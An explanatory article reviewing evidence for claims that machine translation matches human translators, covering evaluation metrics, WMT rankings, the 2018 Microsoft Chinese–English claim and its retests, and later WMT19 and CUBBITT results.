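# Do Claims of Human-Level Machine Translation Survive Testing on Unfamiliar and Noisy Text?

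## What does it mean to say that a machine translates as well as a human?

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one language into text in another. *Human parity* is the claim that the result is as good as a human translator's. Research groups have made that claim several times since 2016, mostly about news text and not always with the same meaning. In *It's my Parity and I'll Cry if I Want To*, a column for the trade magazine *MultiLingual*, Tinsley lists some definitions in use: a person judges the machine's translation equivalent to a human's, the two get the same score under some scoring method, or the two are statistically indistinguishable. Microsoft researchers used the statistical definition in the best-known claim, made in 2018 for Chinese–English news. According to Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity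 in Language Translation*, that claim rested on finding no significant difference between judges' ratings of the machine's output and of a professional translation.

A lot then hangs on which texts the judges saw, and on how they turned an opinion about a translation into a number.

### How the systems produce a translation

Older neural translation systems have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the source text (the text to be translated) into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one word or word piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, based on the source and what it has written so far, and picks a likely one. Developers train both parts on millions of sentences paired with their translations. Most of these systems translate one sentence at a time.

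A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers train to predict the next word piece in large amounts of text in many languages. To get a translation, a user gives it an instruction followed by the source text, often a whole document, and the model continues with the translation. Developers often train it further on translations. Some also use extra computation on each passage. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model write a series of candidate translations, then had LLMs compare every pair of candidates to choose the best one.

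### Test sets, references and WMT

A test set is a collection of source texts that researchers use to compare systems, and a reference translation is a human translation of those texts. Programs that score translations can use the reference as an answer key. In a parity study, the reference also represents human performance, so a careless one makes the machine look better.

Much of the public evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers gather new source texts, have professional agencies translate them, send the sources to any team that wants to compete, and have people score the teams' translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Competing teams entered 36 of the systems, and the organisers added the rest,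 mainly LLMs. People scored translations for about half of the language pairs.

For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every entry and warned that many language pairs would have no human reference. In its notes for the companion task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) adds that the existing references are machine output that people corrected or that software selected and reviewed. A corrected machine translation may be a good reference for scoring, but it is not an independent human translation to compare with machine output, so the 2026 round provides less direct evidence about parity than earlier rounds.

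A *domain* is a kind of text with its own subject, style and origin, so a cardiologist's letter and a football report belong to different domains. *Out-of-domain text* is text of a kind that is rare or absent in a system's training data, as a knitting pattern would be for a system trained on news and parliamentary debates. *Noisy text* has typing errors, slang, non-standard spelling, mixed languages or speech-recognition errors, as in "omg cant beleive they canceld it tbh". *Translationese* is text that is itself a translation, and it tends to be simpler than original writing and closer to the language it was translated from. A German article translated from English may contain "das macht Sinn", a word-for-word copy of "that makes sense", which is easy for a system to translate back into English. For this reason, the WMT organisers now use only texts originally written in the source language.

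### Scores from programs

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures word overlap with the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP penalises short output. It equals 1 if the output (length c) is at least as long as the reference (length r), and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

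If the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" has the reference translation "The dog ran outside", then the output "The dog dashed out" is fine and "The dog stayed inside" is badly wrong. Each output shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs with the reference, and nothing longer, so BLEU gives them the same score. The hope is that such errors even out when the program adds up its counts over a whole test set.

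A trained metric learns from human scores instead. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a language model that turns text in many languages into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The program computes a vector for the source (s), the machine's output (h) and the reference (r). It then passes h, r, the element-by-element products h×s and h×r, and the absolute differences |h−s| and |h−r| to a small network that outputs a score. Training adjusts the networks to minimise the squared difference between that score and the human score. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a later version that omits the reference.

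Rei and colleagues tested their metric, COMET, on pairs of translations of the same sentence whose human scores were more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. For English–German, their published correlations imply that one COMET model gave the judges' preferred translation the higher score in about 70 per cent of pairs, compared with about 62 per cent for BLEU. The COMET model still disagreed with the judges on about 30 per cent of pairs, even though people found the differences large. Some of that disagreement is surely due to noise in the human scores.

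An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess a translation. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) prompts the model to list major and minor errors. In 2025, WMT's organisers used two LLM judges alongside trained metrics to choose which systems went on to human evaluation. Developers can train their systems to score well on any such judge or metric, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

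### Scores from people

In *direct assessment*, the simplest method of human evaluation, a judge reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. WMT made this its official method in 2017 and standardised each judge's scores to correct for some judges being stricter than others. The method is quick but does not record what the judge thought was wrong.

*MQM*, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, works the other way round. Professional translators mark each error with a type and a severity, and a formula produces the score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, published the weights that WMT's later MQM work builds on:

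| Severity | Type of error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation (the whole segment is garbled) | 25 |
| Major | Any other | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Any other | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't harm the meaning. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, the sentence or short passage that they score as a unit, so the penalty runs from 0 to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to separate systems.

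The choice of evaluation method can reverse a result. In the 2020 Chinese–English comparison, a professional human translation came last of nine in WMT's own crowd-worker ratings. Under MQM, it came second of ten, behind only another human translation.

*ESA*, or Error Span Annotation, is a compromise between the two methods. Judges mark errors as minor or major without naming their type, then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) found that ESA took a typical annotator 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and didn't require MQM specialists.

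One of their examples shows how the two differ. The English source is "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." A system's German version, "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt", means "All cabbages, kale, lard are transplanted" and has two mistranslations. Under MQM, "lard" for "chard" is plainly a major error and adds 5 points. The severity of "cabbages" for "collards" is arguable. An annotator who thinks it would mislead no reader marks it as minor, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6, while one who imagines a gardener reading it marks it as major, for a total of 5 + 5 = 10. Freitag and colleagues averaged the totals of three annotators per segment, so totals of 10, 10 and 6 would give 8.7.

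An ESA judge highlights the same two words, picks a severity for each, and then sets an overall score with a slider. The judge in this case chose 17, which falls between 0 (no meaning preserved) and 33 (some meaning preserved) on the guidelines' scale. Judges don't calculate the score from the marks, but learn the scale from practice items. For a source sentence about a dog running outside, "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and should get 80, while "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should get 20. Although judges use no formula, Kocmi and colleagues found that the weights that best predicted their overall scores counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one, very near MQM's ratio of 5.

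Human scores are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English–Japanese translations, and two people's scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. Showing three translations side by side cut the difference to 17 points and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. WMT included side-by-side judging in its plans for 2026.

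### From scores to ranks and clusters

With noise of that size, a lead of one or two points may be due to chance, so WMT reports ranges. The organisers average each system's scores over all segments and sort the systems by that average. They then compare every pair of systems with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which orders the score differences on each segment by size and checks whether they favour one system more than chance would explain. The threshold is p < 0.05, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur less than one time in twenty if the two systems were equal.

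Here is the top of the 2025 English–Ukrainian ranking by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro is Google's model and GPT-4.1 is OpenAI's. The other machine systems are competitors' entries.

| Rank range | Translation | Average ESA score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 |
| 1–3 | Algharb | 90.0 |
| 1–3 | Wenyiil | 89.5 |
| 4–5 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.4 |
| 4–5 | GemTrans | 88.2 |
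| 6–7 | GPT-4.1 | 87.9 |
| 5–8 | Human | 87.3 |
| 7–9 | UvA-MT | 86.4 |
| 8–13 | CommandA-WMT | 86.3 |

The human translation ranks seventh. The nearest system above it that is significantly better is Shy-hunyuan-MT, in fourth place, so the range starts at 5. The nearest system below it that is significantly worse is CommandA-WMT, in ninth, so the range ends at 8.

A *cluster* is a group of systems whose ranges overlap, directly or through a chain, and don't overlap with any range outside the group. The top cluster here has three systems. The next runs from fourth place to sixteenth because a chain of overlapping ranges connects its systems. Two systems can therefore share a cluster even when a test shows a difference between them.

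### Three things that "parity" can mean

The most modest version of the claim is that a test found no significant difference between machine and human translations of one test set. The 2018 claim took this form, and so does any WMT result in which a system shares the human translation's rank range. Such a result does not rule out a real gap. In the 2025 English–Korean ranking, which used MQM, the human translation and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both in the range 1–3, yet the average penalty was 1.9 points for the human and 2.7 for Gemini, about 40 per cent more. That difference may have been due to chance, or the test may have had too few segments to establish it. Showing that any gap is negligible requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference stays within a margin that the researchers fixed beforehand.

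A stronger claim is that a machine translates a whole kind of text, such as news or fiction, as well as a human does. Testing that claim requires a sample that represents the whole kind. The English literary material in WMT's 2025 test set was the first two chapters of a single amateur story. If a system matched a professional on those chapters, that would be little evidence that it could do the same for novels in general.

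In its strongest sense, the claim means that a machine is as reliable as a human on any text a user might supply, which is also roughly what a newspaper reader takes "as good as a human translator" to mean. No average can establish this. Suppose a translator makes one minor error in each of 100 segments, while a system translates 96 segments perfectly and turns four into gibberish. Under the MQM weights, both get 100 penalty points, an average of 1 per segment, but somebody translating a contract would not think them equally good.

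Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, argues that the term itself does harm. Part of his case is conceptual. "Superhuman" comes from games such as Go, where everyone can see who has won, whereas a translation has no unique right answer and nothing to win. That seems to prove less than he wants. Judges can count mistranslations in two versions of a text without believing that one ideal version exists. Another part has aged: he wrote that most systems worked sentence by sentence, and that they therefore often chose the wrong pronoun when the clue to a person's gender lay in another sentence. In WMT's 2025 test GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the material as whole documents. (Taking in a whole document does not guarantee the right pronoun, of course, but the old structural obstacle has gone.)

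Poibeau's complaint about scope holds up better. The parity results he reviewed covered a few languages and short, informative news items that can be translated literally. He estimated that neural translation then worked well for 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The researchers stated such limits in their papers, but the limits did not appear in titles or headlines. *TechRadar* reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese "as well as a human translator". Poibeau's other example is the French edition of a textbook on deep learning, which the press celebrated as twelve hours' work by a computer. People had spent about three months preparing the experiment, including translating some 200 technical terms by hand, and then spent ten weeks revising the output.

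## Why did the 2018 claim of parity for Chinese–English news fail to hold up?

The series of claims began with Google in September 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the company's new system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some of their test sets. Bilingual raters had scored translations of 500 sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English into Spanish, the system averaged 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 4.26 and 4.64, so a clear gap remained. The researchers added that the sentences were fairly simple, and that the raters, who saw them without context, did not always fully understand them. The dispute two years later centred on the use of isolated sentences.

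### What Microsoft tested

In March 2018 Microsoft announced a system that could translate sentences of Chinese news into English "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". The evidence came from *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018).

The best-scoring system behind the claim, Combo-6, combined nine Transformer models, a type of encoder–decoder network introduced in 2017. Each model produced its eight best translations of a sentence, and a separate program trained to rank candidates picked one. The models learned from 18 million sentence pairs, and some of them from tens of millions more. Several also used two newer training methods. In *dual learning*, one model translates a Chinese sentence into English, and a second model computes how probable the original Chinese is, given that English. A high probability counts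 as a reward for the first model, which can therefore learn from untranslated Chinese text. In a *deliberation network*, one decoder produces a draft and another revises it using the whole draft. On the test set, a plain Transformer scored 24.2 BLEU, the best system from WMT's 2017 competition scored 26.4, and Combo-6 scored 28.4. All of the models translated one sentence at a time.

Hassan and colleagues used WMT's 2017 Chinese–English news test set, which has 2,001 sentences. They distrusted the human translation that came with it, so they ordered a new one from an agency and told the translators not to use online translation. They then paid bilingual crowd workers online to rate translations. Workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time, in random order, with one English version, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers deliberately damaged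 some versions to catch workers who weren't paying attention.

The researchers ran six rounds with 15 workers each. Three rounds used the same sample of sentences, and the other three used fresh samples. The scores below are in standard deviations above each worker's own average.

| Round | Agency's human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first round | 0.186 | 0.256 |
| Sample 1, second round | 0.233 | 0.225 |
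| Sample 1, third round | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Sample 2 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Sample 3 | 0.251 | 0.147 |
| Sample 4 | 0.254 | 0.179 |

No round showed a significant difference between the human and machine translations, which is what the researchers' definition of parity required. Their headline result pooled the three rounds on the first sample and put the machine slightly ahead, at 69.0 points out of 100 against 68.5. They did not pool the other samples because they worried this would upset the standardisation. Still, the human translation scored higher in five of the six rounds, including all three on fresh sentences. A reader of the full results in 2018 could reasonably have suspected that the human translation was slightly better and that the test was too weak to confirm it.

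### Half of the Chinese had started as English

At the time, WMT saved money by using one test set for both Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese translation. About half of the sentences came from Chinese articles that translators had put into English, and the rest came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese. So roughly a thousand of the 2,001 Chinese sentences that Microsoft's system translated into English had themselves been translated from English.

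In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) tested whether the text's original language mattered. They took 49 of the test set's 169 documents, 41 originally written in Chinese (299 sentences) and 8 in English (204 sentences). Five judges ranked three translations of each sentence, by the agency, Microsoft and Google Translate, with ties allowed. They read each document in order and could see the source sentences before and after the one they were ranking. The researchers converted the 6,675 pairwise preferences into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for rating game players from their wins and losses. On original Chinese, the human translation was rated 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On Chinese translated from English, Microsoft's system led by 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

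The same pattern was already present in Microsoft's own data. Toral and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the crowd workers' ratings of original Chinese sentences, allowing for sentence length and for differences between workers, and found the human translation significantly better. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the ratings behind the headline result by original language:

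| Average rating (0–100) | Original Chinese | Chinese translated from English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| WMT's own English text | 61.1 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

So the tie was an average of a human lead of 2.8 points and a machine lead of 3.8. Graham and colleagues also found that the thousands of ratings covered only 181 different sentences, with about nine ratings for each translation.

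The last row of the table covers articles that were first written in English, so WMT's English text is the original article rather than a translation. Even so, the crowd workers gave it 63.0 and the machine's English 73.8. They were rating how well the English matched the Chinese, and the Chinese translators had presumably strayed from the original English.

In one example from Toral and colleagues, an English article contained the line "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). WMT's Chinese version was ungrammatical and implied that the loft was carrying out the makeover. The agency's translator rendered that Chinese as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", and Microsoft's system rendered it as "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professional translators on the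 panel rightly preferred the machine's version. But the system had done better at recovering English from clumsy Chinese, a task that rarely arises when someone needs a Chinese newspaper translated.

Translationese is easier for a machine to translate partly because it is simpler than original writing. Toral and colleagues compared the range of vocabulary in equal amounts of text from each half of the test set by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio was 13 per cent higher for original Chinese. A system will make fewer mistakes when a text has fewer rare words and unusual turns of phrase, while a competent human translator could cope with them anyway. In the table above, the machine gained 9.5 points from the easier half and the human translator only 2.9.

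The effect also occurs in other languages. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) compared the two kinds of source text in 17 translation directions from WMT's 2016–2018 competitions. In all 17, the leading system received higher scores from human raters when the source text was itself a translation. The increase was about 25 points for English–Turkish in 2017 but almost nothing for Russian–English in 2018.

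### What a single sentence hides

Microsoft's crowd workers saw only single sentences from each article. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) measured what difference that made. They used only articles by Chinese authors, about eight sentences long on average, and recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience. Four of the translators compared the agency's version with Microsoft's and chose the one that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. Four others, all native English speakers, chose the better English without seeing the Chinese. Each translator judged both single sentences in random order and whole articles.

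| Question | Judges saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is truer to the meaning? | Sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Which is truer to the meaning? | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Which is better English? | Sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead in the first row is not statistically significant, but all three human leads are. Using professional judges and original Chinese text was therefore not enough to show which translation conveyed the meaning better. When the judges saw the whole article, their preference shifted from the machine translation to the human one.

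These numbers are small, and the first row is the least reliable because it comes from only two translators. The researchers discarded the other two's sentence judgements after discovering that those two had also seen the full articles. One remaining translator favoured the machine by 59 to 42 on sentences but by only 26 to 24 on articles. The other was split 44 to 44 on sentences and favoured the human translation by 25 to 10 on articles. It is reassuring that both shifted toward the human translation when judging articles, but two people are too few to measure the effect of context precisely. The translators also often disagreed with each other.

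The joint paper that Läubli and colleagues published in 2020 contains an example of an error that context reveals. A Chinese report about a festival in Hong Kong names the festival in its first two sentences, using the same characters each time. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times, but Microsoft's system wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. The error is obvious to somebody who reads the two sentences together, but somebody who gets only the second, in English, has no particular reason to suspect it.

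A judge who has the Chinese source might catch that mistake even when shown the sentence alone, but knowing Chinese may not help with pronouns. Another article in the test set is about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. The system wrote "his family" where the Chinese has no pronoun, and the name doesn't show whether the shooter is a man or a woman. A judge would need the rest of the article, or some knowledge of the sport, to see that "his" is wrong.

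Human translators read the whole article, which a sentence-by-sentence system cannot do. Rating sentences in isolation therefore removes the human translator's advantage and hides a weakness that readers of the machine translation would encounter.

The bottom half of the table points to another gap in Microsoft's test, which assessed only meaning. When professional translators judged the English by itself, they preferred the human version even in single sentences. This surprised the researchers, since fluency was supposed to be the strong point of neural systems. They suggest that most of the judges who compared meaning were native Chinese speakers and may have been more comfortable with English that follows the Chinese closely.

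### Does it take a professional to notice?

The judges in Toral and colleagues' study were two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications. For text originally written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings produced a rating of 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's system. The researchers' rankings produced ratings of 1.32 and 0.94, which was not a significant difference, so the claim of parity would have stood on their rankings alone.

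The professionals also agreed with each other more. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of judgements on which two people agree and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two professionals reached 0.254 and the non-experts 0.130. Both are low.

Toral and colleagues think that people without translation training miss subtle errors and so rate translations as more alike. An earlier study they cite, covering 11 languages, found that crowd workers rated machine output more generously than professionals did. Non-experts can also overrate a human translation. In one passage from the half of the test set originally written in English, the agency's human translation misspelled "Angeles" and dropped the words for "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked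 it below the machine's version, while two of the three non-experts rated them equal.

However, results from two professionals are weak evidence for a general rule, and the panels differed in native language as well as training. All three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English. Graham and colleagues also found evidence against such a rule. They repeated the comparison with crowd workers on the 0–100 scale, but used only text originally written in Chinese and presented the sentences in order within their documents. The workers rated about 900 different sentences per translation and scored the human translation significantly higher, at an average of 80.3 against 76.5 for Combo-6.

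So crowd workers can notice the gap if they get enough suitable texts in context. Professional judges probably make a test more sensitive, but their absence did not produce the 2018 tie. Graham and colleagues had complained that both 2018 retests relied on a handful of judges with low agreement and on an older ranking method. The rerun used many more judges and Microsoft's own type of scale, and the human translation still came out ahead.

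### Which human?

The 2018 study defined "human quality" by the work of one translation agency. Toral and colleagues found so many grammatical errors and mistranslations in the agency's English that they suspected it came from inexperienced translators or was badly corrected machine output. Hassan and colleagues, however, had checked for overlap with online translation services and considered it negligible. If Toral and colleagues are right, the system was compared with weak human translations and was still judged worse on text originally written in Chinese.

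For their joint 2020 paper, the groups behind the two 2018 retests combined their results and added new experiments. They ordered a second human translation from a different agency, which had a native English speaker revise the text. The revision made the translation less faithful to the Chinese. Professional translators who read whole articles preferred the first agency's version on accuracy by 64 per cent to 27. The second agency's version led the machine's on accuracy by only 50 per cent to 41, which was not a significant difference. On meaning alone, the system would have been at parity with the second agency by the 2018 definition, but not with the first. On the quality of the English, the second agency beat the machine by 61 per cent to 18.

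One author, who is bilingual, then marked the errors in all three versions of 150 sentences, without knowing which version was which. Each figure is the number of sentences with at least one error of that kind.

| Error | First agency | Second agency | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
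| Other errors that need context to spot | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The second agency did poorly on meaning because its reviser had left words out to smooth the English. Combo-6 differs from both agencies mainly in wrong words and word order.

The last row shows few context errors and no significant differences between the versions, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Some of the errors in names also count as context errors, since they were inconsistencies between sentences. But most of the machine's extra mistakes were of a kind that can occur within one sentence. The judges who saw single sentences still did not mark it down for them. A plausible reason is that readers of a whole article know its subject, so they notice a wrongly chosen word more easily. In one example, the machine gave the "lines" by which the sweet potato reached China, where the first agency had "channels".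 A reader following the history of the sweet potato will probably notice that sooner than one who sees the sentence alone.

Absolute error rates from different studies are hard to compare. Hassan and colleagues examined 500 of Combo-6's sentences and found wrong words in under 8 per cent, whereas the 2020 count gives 57 per cent for nearly the same category. The samples differed, but the main cause must be the annotator's strictness, because the 2020 annotator also found wrong words in a third of the human translations. The 2020 count is still informative because one person, working blind, applied the same standard to all three versions.

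The paper ends with five recommendations for anyone who compares machines with human translators:

1. Choose professional translators as judges.
2. Evaluate whole documents, not sentences.
3. Evaluate the fluency of the translation as well as its accuracy.
4. Do not heavily edit the human translations for fluency.
5. Use source texts that were originally written in the source language.

The evidence behind the recommendations is uneven. The fifth has the best support, from Microsoft's own ratings and from Zhang and Toral's 17 directions. The second and third rest mainly on one experiment with eight translators, although Graham and colleagues' rerun is consistent with the second. The fourth rests on one revised translation by one agency. The researchers acknowledge that they had few judges, one language direction and one kind of text. Even so, WMT's organisers acted quickly, and in 2019 they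 switched to original source texts and gave judges access to the surrounding document. The recommendations leave out Toral and colleagues' 2018 advice that experienced professionals should translate the test set from scratch.

### Which part of the claim stands

Hassan and colleagues made it possible for others to challenge their claim by publishing the translations and every rating, which each of the retests used. Their lead author also commented on a draft of the paper by Toral and colleagues. They used WMT's method but improved it by showing judges the source text instead of a possibly faulty reference, repeating the test on several samples and replacing a human translation that they thought was poor. They wrote that parity on one test set, against one set of human translations, would not automatically extend to other languages or subjects, and that it did not mean the system made no errors.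 The company's announcement also quoted one team member who called Chinese–English news a "best-case situation" for data, and another who said that the system had not yet been tested on real-time news.

The claim fails even within those limits. Hassan and colleagues concluded that, for Chinese–English news, their system's quality was at parity with professional human translation. On news that Chinese journalists wrote, both 2018 retests and the 2019 rerun found the agency's translation significantly better when judges had context, and Microsoft's own ratings of isolated sentences were also higher for the agency's translation. It remains true that crowd workers who rated isolated sentences from a mixed test set did not score the human translation significantly higher. That result meets the researchers' chosen definition of parity, but Graham and colleagues' calculations imply that a test that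 small could easily have missed a real difference.

Combo-6 was still a technical advance. On text originally written in Chinese, crowd workers gave it 64.3 points, compared with 50.9 for Microsoft's public translation service at the time and 48.5 for Google's. In the 2019 rerun, it tied with Google output that people had corrected by hand. Graham and colleagues concluded only that this system did not match human translators on this test, not that no other system could.

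## Did later claims of parity and superhuman translation fare better?

In August 2019, WMT's organisers reported that machines had equalled or beaten human translators of news in three of the nine language directions where they could compare the two. They used only texts originally written in the source language and had the translations judged in context.

### The WMT 2019 claims

*Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports that judges scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 for how adequately it conveyed the meaning. Bilingual judges compared translations out of English with the English source. The organisers had too few native English speakers who knew the other language well, so crowd workers compared translations into English with a human reference.

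Facebook's system came out ahead of the other machines in all three directions. The table shows average scores, with standardised scores in brackets.

| Direction | Facebook's system | Human translation | Organisers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 90.3 (0.347) | 90.3 (0.240) | Machine better |
| English to Russian | 88.5 (0.506) | 89.5 (0.536) | Tie |
| German to English | 81.6 (0.146) | 79.0 (0.027) | Tie |

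The "superhuman" result for English to German depends on standardising the scores. Before standardisation, Facebook's system and the human translator had the same average, and two Microsoft systems scored higher than both. Barrault and colleagues pointed this out and warned readers not to overvalue the signs of parity. In the other six directions, all out of English, the human translation was significantly better than every system. The gap was widest for Lithuanian, at 90.5 points to 72.8.

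Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019) built Facebook's system and describe it in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*. It was a group of large Transformer models that translated one sentence at a time. Much of the training data came from *back-translation*. For English to German, this means having another model translate German news sentences into English, then training on the resulting pairs, so that the system learns to produce German from sentences Germans wrote. The researchers then trained the models a little longer on news text, including WMT's test sets from earlier years.

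For each sentence, the system produced 50 candidate translations and picked the one with the highest value of

log P(y|x) + λ₁ log P(x|y) + λ₂ log P(y)

where x is the source sentence and y the candidate. The first term is the translation model's probability for the candidate. The second comes from a model that translates in the opposite direction, and it tends to be low if the candidate leaves out part of the source. The third comes from a language model and favours fluent text. The researchers tuned the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on old test sets.

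### Toral's retest

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, suspected that three features of the 2019 set-up had helped the machines, and he changed each of them:

- WMT's judges saw the sentences of an article in order, but one at a time, and could not look ahead or back. Toral's judges saw the neighbouring source sentences and had the whole source article in a separate file.
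- WMT had used crowd workers and researchers. Toral recruited eight translators, plus six non-translators with an advanced knowledge of the source language.
- WMT's judges had compared English translations with a human reference. Toral's compared them with the German source.

He also had judges rank the competing translations side by side, with ties allowed, instead of scoring them. The judges covered the first 20 articles of each test set, a little over 300 sentences per direction. German to English had two human translations. WMT's judges had used one as the reference and scored the other against it.

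| Comparison | Judges | Preferred machine | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 translators | 35% | 37% |
| English to German | 3 non-translators | 42% | 37% |
| English to Russian | 4 translators | 34% | 42% |
| English to Russian | 2 non-translators | 36% | 46% |
| German to English, WMT's reference | 2 translators | 40% and 46% | 39% and 42% |
| German to English, WMT's reference | 1 non-translator | 59% | 22% |
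| German to English, second translation | 2 translators | 34% and 35% | 46% and 57% |
| German to English, second translation | 1 non-translator | 66% | 19% |

(For German to English, Toral gives each translator's figures separately.)

The claim for Russian failed with both professional and non-professional judges. The human translation already had a small lead of one point in WMT's own results, and its lead in Toral's comparison was statistically significant. His test somewhat overstates the significance, because it counts several people's verdicts on the same sentence as independent evidence. Only two of the six judges individually had a significant preference, though five clearly leaned towards the human translation.

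For German to English, the result depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. The translators had no significant preference between Facebook's system and WMT's reference, but they clearly preferred the second human translation to the machine's, and they also preferred it to the reference. Toral thinks WMT's crowd workers had marked the second translation down because its wording differed from the reference they were judging against. As a rough check, he used BLEU to measure how much each version overlapped with the reference. The machine's output scored 35.9, and the second human translation scored only 21.9.

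The only non-translator who judged this direction strongly favoured the machine. This is weak evidence because it is one person's preference, and that person agreed very little with the two translators (kappa of 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.32 between the translators).

For English to German, Toral rejected the claim of superhuman quality but accepted parity. Leaving out ties, the two translators chose the human version in 222 of 432 verdicts, or 51 per cent, and the true share could plausibly be from about 47 to 56 per cent. For Russian, where Toral rejected parity, the translators chose the human version in 55 per cent of verdicts. The German result is therefore weak evidence of parity, because the test could have missed a human lead as large as the Russian one.

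It is also unclear how much the extra context mattered. In a questionnaire afterwards, the translators rated how often they used the full article at 1.4 on average and the neighbouring sentences at 2.9, on a scale where 1 meant "never" and 2 meant "rarely". Seeing the two versions side by side may have mattered more than the context.

Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020) checked the same three directions in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*. For each direction, they collected at least 15 ratings of each translation of 540 segments. The raters were crowd workers who saw the source segment but not the article around it. The researchers then looked for segments where one translation averaged below 50 points and the other above.

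| Direction | Only the machine failed | Only the human failed |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 12 | 0 |
| English to German | 2 | 3 |
| German to English | 7 | 6 |

In one of the Russian cases, an English article mentioned "an unknown person on Capitol Hill", meaning somebody who worked in Congress. The system's Russian translation implied that the person was standing on a hill. That translation averaged 3 points, while the human one averaged 79.

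These results fit Toral's better than they first seem to, because the human translation in the German-to-English comparison was apparently WMT's reference, which Toral's translators also found no better than the machine. But some of the ratings are odd. For a German sentence about Elon Musk's plan to take Tesla private, the machine's "take Tesla off the stock market" averaged 96 points and the human translator's "take Tesla off the stock exchange" averaged 7. No reasonable reader would rate those so differently, so a few of the human translator's apparent failures may be errors by the judges.

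### CUBBITT and the difference between meaning and style

Another claim concerned CUBBITT, a system developed mainly at Charles University in Prague. In WMT's 2018 competition, judges who saw isolated sentences scored its English-to-Czech translations significantly above those of a professional agency. CUBBITT's developers, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, retested that result in *Transforming machine translation* (*Nature Communications*, 2020). They first confirmed that the system's lead also held on articles originally written in English, so translationese did not explain it.

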